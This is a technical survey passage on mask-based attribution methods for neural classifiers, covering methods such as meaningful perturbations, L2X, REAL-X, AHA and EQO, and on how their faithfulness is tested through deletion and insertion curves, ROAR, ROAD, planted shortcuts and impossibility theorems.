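Mask values can be soft (anywhere from 0 to 1) or binary (only 0 or 1). Gradient descent can adjust soft values directly, but they produce inputs such as the word "excellent" scaled to a third of its usual value. Binary masks avoid this, but the choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training usually replaces it with a random value close to 0 or 1.

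A method can either penalize each part it marks, as β does in the Latent Attention Network's loss, or fix the number of parts in advance. Fixing the number makes masks easier to compare across images, but someone has to choose it.

### Meaningful perturbations

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimise one soft mask per image. Their main version looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. With r(u) for the mask value at pixel u, it minimises

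λ₁ Σᵤ r(u) + λ₂ Σᵤ |∇r(u)|^β + E[p_c(x̃)]

The first term penalises replaced pixels. The second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, written ∇r, which favours smooth masks. The third is the probability of class c for the altered image x̃, averaged over small random shifts between image and mask. Fong and Vedaldi usually replaced pixels with a strongly blurred copy of the image. They optimised a mask of 28 by 28 values for 300 steps and enlarged it to the size of the photograph.

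The search's starting point matters when inputs are redundant. In the full three-word review, the gradient for each praise word is zero, so a search that starts with nothing replaced gets no signal to replace either one. If both praise words are already replaced, restoring either one raises the score by 3, and a search with a low penalty for replaced words leaves them both out. For images, Fong and Vedaldi start with a circular mask just large enough to cause 99 percent of the score drop that blurring the whole image would cause.

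For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", one mask unexpectedly marked the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then covered each by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. Among the training photographs they looked at for this class, more seemed to contain spoons than jars. The manual test is better evidence than the mask because it used a simple change that no optimiser had chosen.

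Their early masks, learned without the smoothness term and the random shifts, could lower the classifier's score by adding patterns to the image rather than removing the object. In one photograph, the mask was supposed to delete a pole, but it put sharp artificial patterns in the sky. In another, it drew swirls along the rim of a cup. Constant colours and noise caused this more easily than blurring, because they create sharper contrasts.

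To check the final masks, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed them further, made them binary and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The scores fell quickly whether the masked area contained blur, noise or a constant colour. A mask that worked only through a fine pattern in the blur would probably have failed this test.

Two later methods change how the mask is found. Dabkowski and Gal, in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), train a network to predict masks. Their objective combines preservation and destruction, so the kept region should be enough to identify the class and the rest of the image should not. In 2019, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced extremal perturbations, which again use a separate search for each image but fix the mask's area. For each area, the method searches for the smooth region that best preserves the score.

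### Masks for text

L2X, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, selects important words or sentences. It trains two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and chooses which parts to keep, and a predictor receives only those parts and has to output the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give its objective, which in terms of a replacement mask r is to maximise

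E[log q(y | (1 − r)·x)], with at most k parts kept

Here q is the predictor, y is the label, and the selector draws r based on x. If the goal is to explain a classifier, y can be the classifier's own output. INVASE, a closely related method, penalizes each kept part instead of fixing k.

DiffMask (De Cao et al., 2020) leaves the original language model frozen. A small network takes the model's hidden states as input and predicts, for each word, whether a learned vector can replace it. Training minimises the expected number of words kept, subject to a limit on how much the model's output may change.

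Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, also keep the classifier frozen. They train mask networks, for both images and text, to keep the classifier's output accurate with as small a mask as possible. On IMDB film reviews, a recurrent classifier was 84.7 percent accurate on the full text and 81.8 percent accurate on the masked text, so the masks changed the classifier's label for at least 2.9 percent of the reviews. Words such as "worst" and "terrible" had high weights, but the name "Harrison" also counted as strongly positive. Replacing the actor's name would test whether the classifier uses it as a shortcut.

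### Training on insertion and deletion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a mask network on the same measures that researchers use to compare maps. In their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), the network outputs one value per pixel, and the main training loss is the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve.

These curves depend on the order of the pixels, and a small change in a value usually leaves the order the same. The gradient is then zero. AHA therefore replaces sorting with a soft assignment of regions to ranks. It compares each region's value aᵢ with evenly spaced target values pⱼ:

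Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)² / τ

It exponentiates these numbers, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to one. During training it also adds random noise so that the network tries different orders. Suppose there are two regions, the targets are 1 and 0.5, and the temperature τ is 0.1. Without noise, values of 0.9 and 0.2 give the first region a weight of 0.97 for the top rank, while values of 0.6 and 0.5 give it 0.62. A small change in either value now shifts these weights. Adding up each region's weights for the first k ranks gives a soft mask for k regions.

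Schinagl and colleagues report the following ImageNet results for each classifier's predicted class, averaged over black, grey and blurred reference images. ViT-B/16 is a transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network without attention layers. TIS removes sets of image patches, and MDA searches for the best order of patches separately for each image.

| Classifier | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
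|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| ViT-B/16 | MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, 3 extra steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.005 |
| ConvNeXt | AHA, 3 extra steps | 0.158 | 0.608 | 0.313 |

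The extra steps adjust the mask network to a single image. On the convolutional network, AHA was much better at deletion, but Grad-CAM still had the higher insertion score. Training AHA for ViT-B/16 took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, so it takes less total time than TIS only when producing more than about 14,000 maps.

A mask network can also describe a classifier other than the one under examination. Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 after adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses. The mask network for the original ViT-B/16 marked the circle only after several extra training steps with the retrained classifier.

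AHA scores well on the measures it optimises, so those scores alone are weak evidence that its maps are faithful. It also did best on ROAD, scoring 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS. ROAD is a variant of the removal test that fills gaps with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels. It is not part of the training loss, but it still ranks maps by the classifier's output on altered images.

The methods so far fit into one scheme:

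| Method | Search | Aim | Mask values | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Attention Networks | trained network or one input | preserve | soft | priced |
| Meaningful perturbations | one input | destroy or preserve | soft | priced |
| Real-time saliency | trained network | both | soft | priced |
| Extremal perturbations | one input | preserve | smooth, nearly binary | fixed |
| L2X | trained network, new predictor | preserve | binary | fixed |
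| INVASE | trained network, new predictor | preserve | binary | priced |
| Explanatory masks | trained network | preserve | soft | priced |
| DiffMask | trained network | preserve | nearly binary | minimised under a limit on output change |
| AHA | trained network | both | ranking | all sizes |

### Answers hidden in the shape of the mask

L2X and INVASE train the selector and the predictor together, which creates a weakness. The selector reads the whole input, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of parts. The predictor then only has to learn which choices correspond to which label.

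In the three-word classifier, for example, the selector could encode the label by keeping the entry for "excellent" whenever the label is positive and the entry for "dull" whenever it is not. A predictor that can detect which entry was kept will then always output the right label. But for a positive review that contains only "superb", the mask marks "excellent", even though that word is not in the review and adding it would not change the score.

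Jethani and colleagues proved that such codes are optimal in simple cases. When the input determines the label exactly and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution to an objective like INVASE's keeps at most one part. They then trained L2X on handwritten digits, allowing it to keep only one pixel per image, and its predictor labelled 96.0 percent of the digits correctly. The position of the kept pixel can convey enough information for this accuracy, which its value alone cannot.

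To detect the problem, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on digits from which they had removed pixels at random. Each pixel had a 50 percent chance of staying. The pattern of missing pixels carried no information about the digit, so EVAL-X could not learn a code. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and lets only the selector respond to the predictor's output. BASE-X uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the two networks together:

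| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because they differ mainly in whether the predictor can adapt to the selector. The figure of 11.4 percent is less certain, because it could partly reflect how unusual single-pixel inputs were for EVAL-X. Random removal leaves about 392 of the 784 pixels, and almost never fewer than 340, so EVAL-X was not trained on single pixels. That does not make the L2X masks reliable, since a predictor could not have reached 96 percent from one pixel without a code.

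Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's rank averaged 1.08, and the other three methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. This shows the areas were medically useful, though a classifier could rely on something a radiologist would ignore.

A mask can also omit an input that determines which other inputs matter. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one number decided which of two formulas produced the label. A selector can read this number, keep only the inputs to the right formula and let the predictor infer the formula from the selection. The methods with joint training kept the deciding number for 24 to 62 percent of the examples, whereas REAL-X always kept it. However, REAL-X also kept more irrelevant numbers, which made up 10.7 percent of its selections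 on the first dataset, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE. Similarly, the background of an image can affect which patches Saccader selects without appearing in any of them.

REAL-X still explains a newly trained predictor, not the original classifier. Keeping the original classifier frozen avoids this problem and prevents the classifier from learning a code. But the mask network can still add information. When Phillips and colleagues masked the input of a network that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, its test error fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.831. Their mask network had learned to produce accurate predictions and could output weights above 1, so it may have corrected some of the original network's mistakes rather than only showing which inputs that network used.

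### Tiny sets that keep the label

A mask can also mislead if it keeps so little that no person could recognise the class. Feng and colleagues (2018) studied this in text with a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the prediction stays the same. In their best-known example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the network gave the same answer with higher confidence. People who saw such reduced texts usually could not work out the right answer.

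Carter and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in images and called it overinterpretation. They searched for sufficient input subsets, small sets of pixels that alone keep the classifier's confidence high. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 stayed confident with 95 percent of an image masked, although people could not recognize an object in the remaining pixels.

Such results could come from a fault in the classifier or in the search, and high confidence alone does not show which. Input reduction applied to the three-word review would remove "dull" and then one praise word. The probability of a positive label would rise from 0.73 to 0.95, though nothing would be wrong with the classifier. A classifier must also label every input, even an empty one. If the three-word classifier added a constant of 1 to its score, it would label an empty review positive, and the smallest set of words that keeps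 a positive label would contain no words. An investigator should therefore compare the output for a tiny set with the output for the reference input alone.

The search contributes to this result because it tests many inputs unlike the training data and keeps those that preserve the label. The classifier also contributes, since it could respond to a nonsensical input with low confidence. Carter and colleagues trained new classifiers on images that contained only the selected 5 percent of pixels. These classifiers were nearly as accurate on similarly reduced test images as ordinary classifiers were on whole images. Carter and colleagues concluded that the pixels are valid statistical patterns in the dataset and not just a product of the search.

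This experiment may have a flaw that Jethani and colleagues pointed out in retraining tests generally. A classifier had selected the pixels, so their positions could reveal its label, and a new classifier could learn to read the label from those positions. A fairer test would use a classifier trained on random sets of pixels, as EVAL-X is.

The remedies in both papers change the classifier, so they do not remove the tiny sufficient sets of a classifier that stays in use unchanged. Feng and colleagues continued training with the reduced texts and rewarded the network for being uncertain about them. The words left after reduction then made more sense, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. Carter and colleagues found that averaging several classifiers and training with randomly removed pixels both helped.

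It is therefore reasonable to fault both the classifier's unwarranted confidence and the investigator's reading of a tiny set of words as the reason for the original prediction. The word "did" is sufficient for that prediction when every other word is missing, but this doesn't show that the network relies on "did" when given the whole question. Removing or replacing "did" in the full question would test that directly.

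### Predictions through other internal features

Even a mask that looks plausible can restore a prediction by a different route from the one the classifier took on the original image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a study they revised in 2026, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they optimised the insertion curve as directly as possible. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), finds masks that replace 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of an image. For a replaced share q of N pixels, it minimises

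−s_t(x̃) + β·|Σᵤ r(u) − qN|

where s_t is the score of the predicted class. EQO nests the masks, so that every pixel kept in a smaller set also stays in the larger ones, and averages them into one map.

On ImageNet, EQO's insertion score was 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50, while the best existing methods in the comparison reached 0.487 and 0.566. But its maps were scattered fragments and its deletion scores were the worst of all, so the insertion scores alone don't establish that EQO is the most faithful method.

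To see whether the masked images produced the prediction in the same way as the originals, Zhang and McMillan tested the channels near the end of each network:

1. Run the network on the original image and find the channel whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class most.
2. Set that channel to zero and look for the next one. Stop once the probability has fallen to half.
3. Keep all of those channels at zero and measure the insertion score again.
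4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one. The result is ρ, the share of the score that survives.

A low ρ means the classifier needs the same channels for the masked images as for the original. For the existing methods and the constrained versions of EQO, ρ ranged from 0.339 to 0.424 on VGG-16 and from 0.335 to 0.458 on ResNet-50. For EQO, it was 0.793 on VGG-16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50. Removing an equal number of random channels on VGG-16 left the insertion scores almost unchanged for every method, so the number of channels removed does not explain the drop. EQO also differed from the other methods when Zhang and McMillan used earlier layers or stopped removing channels at other thresholds.

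A mask could have a high ρ even if it keeps real evidence for a class, because an image may contain two separate pieces of evidence and the mask may keep the one that contributed less to the original prediction. The researchers therefore also gave EQO an entirely black image and had it look for a mask that would produce each of the 999 classes the network had not already predicted. EQO succeeded for 94.7 percent of them on VGG-16 and 97.1 percent on ResNet-50.

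This is possible because the replacement value was zero after preprocessing, which is roughly the average colour of the training photographs, a greyish colour rather than black. The mask could therefore combine black and grey into a pattern that the network recognised. The image contained no evidence for any of these classes, so all the evidence came from the mask. A mask can thus supply the answer through its shape even when the classifier is frozen.

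Fong and Vedaldi's artificial patterns in the sky were an early sign of the same problem, and their remedy seems to work fairly well. Extremal perturbations also optimise a class score, but with smooth masks, and their ρ was only 0.368 on VGG-16 and 0.408 on ResNet-50. EQO used a new random colour at every step and still had the problem, so changing the replacement at random is not enough by itself. These results are a reason for caution about Latent Attention Networks, whose loss has no smoothness term, though the comparison included neither them nor AHA.

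### What ClipGrad prevents and what it costs

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, leaves the classifier unchanged and filters the gradients during the search for a mask. It first records every unit's activation on the original image. If the next step would push a unit further from its recorded value, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. Suppose a unit's activation was 2 on the original image and is 2.5 on the masked one. ClipGrad blocks a gradient that would raise it further but allows one that would lower it. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original image.

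On ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ | Success on black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | not tested |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 | not tested |

Both versions scored much lower than EQO on insertion but still did better than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion. The lower score does not necessarily mean they are less faithful, since part of EQO's score came from rerouting. Strict ClipGrad took 1.58 seconds per map on VGG-16, compared with 6.34 for RISE and 33.50 for extremal perturbations. However, Strict ClipGrad needs the activations and gradients of the inner layers, so it does not work on a classifier that only returns outputs.

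A third version, which only stops activations from falling below their original values, had an ordinary ρ of 0.424 on VGG-16 but still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2 percent of the time, so either test alone can miss the problem. Similarity to the original activations is not a reliable substitute for these tests. On VGG-16, integrated gradients led to final-layer activations that pointed even further from the original direction than EQO's did, yet their ρ was only 0.357.

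The evidence is strongest for convolutional networks. On DeiT-Small, a transformer, Zhang and McMillan removed image patches instead of channels, and EQO's ρ of 0.453 was slightly lower than those of two established methods. They also acknowledge that setting channels to zero can put a network into an unnatural state, and that no particular value of ρ marks a map as unfaithful, so ρ can be used to rank methods but not to certify a single map.

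Whether rerouting matters depends on what the mask is for. A rerouted mask correctly shows which pixels are enough to produce a label against a grey background, because the network does output that label. But it is misleading as an explanation of why the network gave the original photograph its label. To study that, an investigator can apply the mask with a replacement that the search never used, and then change only the marked region in the original photograph.

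## Testing attribution methods against known answers

An attribution map is hard to check because nobody knows which inputs an ordinary classifier depends on. Attribution methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore looked for tests with known answers, mostly by retraining classifiers without the pixels a map marks as important or by building classifiers that have to use a planted feature.

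### Why agreement with people is not a test

A correct map can fail the simplest check, which is whether it marks what a person would mark. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four methods to the same film review and classifier. The word "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from the size of the gradient, the lowest from LIME and from the gradient multiplied by the input, and a middling score from integrated gradients. If the classifier has learned that reviews mentioning Eastwood tend to be positive, the map that marks the name is the correct one, even though most readers would prefer a map that ignores it.

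Draelos and Carin raised the same objection to judging maps by their overlap with an object. Judging them by smoothness is no better, because a network's dependence on its input pixels may not be smooth.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion curves do not rely on human judgement, but missingness bias can distort them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the distortion by training a new classifier on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

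1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the dataset's average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in the map's favour.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting, for a total of 1,350.

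Retraining greatly improved accuracy on images with randomly removed pixels. After Hooker and colleagues removed 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random, the original ResNet-50 was 0.5 percent accurate, compared with 76.68 percent on intact photographs. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed mainly because they differed from its training images.

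Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random rankings on all three datasets, at every share of pixels removed. They did no better than an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random rankings either, but two variants did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

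Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object, so ROAR may give a map a better score just for being smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not lower accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which produce smooth maps, did best. The paper's own method did about as well once its maps were smoothed.

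Scatter cannot be the whole explanation, because randomly removed pixels are scattered too, and removing them still did more damage than removing the pixels that the gradient methods chose. The leak that Jethani and colleagues described may contribute, since the positions of randomly removed pixels cannot reveal the label.

### How retraining changes the question

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. They argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably informed the original network too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the original network ignored those pixels. If two features predict the label equally well and the original classifier uses only the first, a classifier retrained without it can switch to the second, and a correct map will fail the test.

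Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 soon lowered the accuracy of the original classifier, a linear formula, but not that of a retrained one. They took this as a sign that the test without retraining was misleading. But the original classifier probably did depend on all 16 features, because they shared a noise term and a linear formula can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones.

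A smaller version makes this visible. Let the label be the sign of z, let η be noise, and let the features be

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = 2z + η, x₃ = η

If each feature also has a tiny amount of noise of its own, the best linear fit is very close to x₂ − x₃, which equals 2z. Replacing x₃ with 0 leaves 2z + η, which has the wrong sign for about 15 percent of inputs if z and η follow the same normal distribution. A retrained classifier can use x₂ − x₁, which equals z, and make almost no mistakes. ROAR would therefore rate x₃ as unimportant, although the original classifier depends on it. Because ROAR measures which inputs a new classifier can do without, a poor ROAR result is only weak evidence that an attribution map is wrong about the original classifier.

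ROAD (remove and debias), from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), tests the original classifier, which the attribution maps describe, without retraining it. It replaces the removed pixels with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels, which makes the removed area harder to recognise. With this filler, retraining hardly changed the ranking of the attribution methods. The rank correlation between the results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD shares ROAR's bias towards blurry maps.

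### Classifiers that must use a planted artefact

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) constructed images and classifiers for which the relative importance of the features was known in advance. Some attribution methods were more likely than others to attribute importance to features that mattered little.

Planting a feature that predicts the label does not ensure that a classifier uses it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. A network trained on it could classify images accurately from the background alone, but also from the animal alone, so there was no basis for expecting a correct attribution map to mark only the background.

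They solved this by making everything except the planted feature useless. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. They then altered the photographs with a positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noisy pixels. Without the planted feature, no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so any classifier that does much better than chance must use the alteration. The test sets had 200 photographs, and the probability of getting 95 percent of them right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴³.

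For an attribution map with values sᵢ, they measured the share that falls within the region F where the alteration can occur:

Attr% = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

F has to include every place where an alteration could appear, because a classifier can also use the absence of one. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, an empty top edge is good evidence for a negative label.

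Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks at r = 0.5, and 70 of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these 70, the share of attribution inside the relevant regions should be close to 100 percent. None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent for regions that covered 40 percent of the image, where a random map would get 40 percent. The maps often highlighted a watermark when it was present, but were less reliable at highlighting the empty place that led to a negative label. SHAP also marked larger watermarks more strongly, which is unhelpful because people most need help with artefacts they can barely see.

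The target of 100 percent is slightly too strict for some of these methods. A network's score could rise a little with the brightness of the feathers even if the watermark determined every label. A gradient map would then correctly give the feathers some weight, because the score responds to them. This might explain part of the shortfall, but not why the same method succeeded with one alteration and failed with another.

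They also varied r to test whether attributions reflect partial dependence. At r = 0.7, a classifier using only the original photograph can reach an accuracy of at most 0.7, while a perfect classifier with the watermark reaches 1. Shapley values computed on accuracy instead of the score then give the watermark at least 80 percent of the credit. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but its share for the other alterations showed no such trend.

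### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent classifier with an attention layer learned this rule with over 97 percent accuracy. The articles received 8.6 percent of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. The recurrent encoder had probably mixed information from different words, as in Jain and Wallace's classifiers.

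In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Over eleven training runs, these articles received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. One run put nearly all its attention on them, and an investigator who trained only that network would have concluded that attention works as an attribution method.

Classifiers that first select words and then read only the selected ones did better. When all the articles matched the label, most of these classifiers selected them almost perfectly. But when only half the articles did, some classifiers also selected articles from the irrelevant half. Those would mislead a reader more than a few random words would, because they look like part of the rule.

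Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods on three kinds of planted shortcut:

- **Single word:** one of two invented words gives the label.
- **Word in context:** the invented word gives the label only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both invented words are present and their order gives the label.

They inserted these words into copies of real texts, labeled the copies by the rule and added them to the ordinary training data, which made it 20 percent larger. To check that the classifiers had learned the rule, they tested them on texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7 percent accurate on these texts, compared with 50 percent for classifiers trained without it.

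They then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. They counted one word for the first kind and two for the others. The classifiers were an LSTM and BERT, a transformer. The results for short film reviews (SST2) and the longer IMDB reviews were:

| Classifier | Method | SST2: single | SST2: context | SST2: order | IMDB: single | IMDB: context | IMDB: order |
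|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Size of gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
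| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

No method was best in every test. The plain gradient found nearly every shortcut in BERT, but in the LSTM it typically found only one word of a pair. Multiplying the gradient by the input (gradient × input) improved the results for the LSTM but ruined them for BERT. A method that worked on single words could still fail on pairs. In the LSTM, gradient × input had perfect precision on single words but missed most of the context shortcut in IMDB reviews.

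Minor settings affected the results as much as the choice of method. For BERT and single words in IMDB reviews, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the reference input and 0.28 with its padding token. Averaging the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length lowered BERT's results to between 0.34 and 0.46, because positive and negative entries cancel. Each figure comes from a single trained network per setting, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

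### Shortcuts the user does not know about

In these tests the researchers knew what to look for. Most people who inspect a map do not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. (Adebayo had also led the 2018 randomisation tests.) They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier used the artefact, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes:

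spurious score = P(label becomes the planted class once the artefact is added)

They counted a classifier as relying on the artefact if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. They then compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. For the tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
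|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: map of the relying classifier against the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image: map of the normal classifier against the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: maps of the two classifiers against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods seem able to find a visible tag (first row), but they mark it almost as much when the classifier ignores it (second row). On the dog photographs, the gradient maps even matched the tag better for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore poor evidence that a classifier relies on the tag. Some of these false alarms may be less wrong than they look, because a spurious score below 0.1 only means that the tag rarely changes the label to the planted class, and the tag could still shift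 the classifier's scores a little.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the third row that the maps would not alert a user who had only untagged images. The figure for guided backpropagation supports this, because its two maps were very similar. The other figures are harder to interpret. On the paper's scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so those maps did differ. But two separately trained networks may differ for many reasons, and an untagged image has no tag for a map to mark. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the test image contained it.

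*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its title that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its method compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, but an investigator with one suspicious network usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class. The median ratings of the classifiers that relied on an artefact were:

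| Explanation | Not warned | Warned about possible artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad maps had some effect on people without a warning, who gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. But a 3 means undecided, and a hospital would need a clearer signal.

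Researchers still use planted features to test new methods, as Schinagl and colleagues did in 2026 with the white circle on photographs of sunglasses. That year, Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, and reported that the method remains sensitive to shortcuts even though it groups pixels by recognisable objects. In their 2025 study of pathway rerouting, Zhang and McMillan instead used black images, which contain no evidence for any class.

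### What an attribution can imply about nearby inputs

Planted features test particular methods on particular classifiers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the score for the input minus the average score for the reference inputs.
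- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

A positive attribution from integrated gradients or SHAP does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect, although people often interpret them this way.

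A single input is enough to see why. Take x = 1 and a reference input of 0, and compare two functions:

f(t) = t

g(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, and 3 − 2t after it

The single-input functions f and g both equal 0 at the reference and 1 at x = 1, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the input an attribution of 1 for each function. But at x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −2, so increasing the input to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8. The attribution alone doesn't show which of the two functions the classifier computes.

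An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. The function that equals 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x after it is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so its attribution is 0, yet it falls steeply at x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure. But a rule would also have a Shapley value of zero if it raised the measure on its own and lowered it by the same amount when combined with a second rule.

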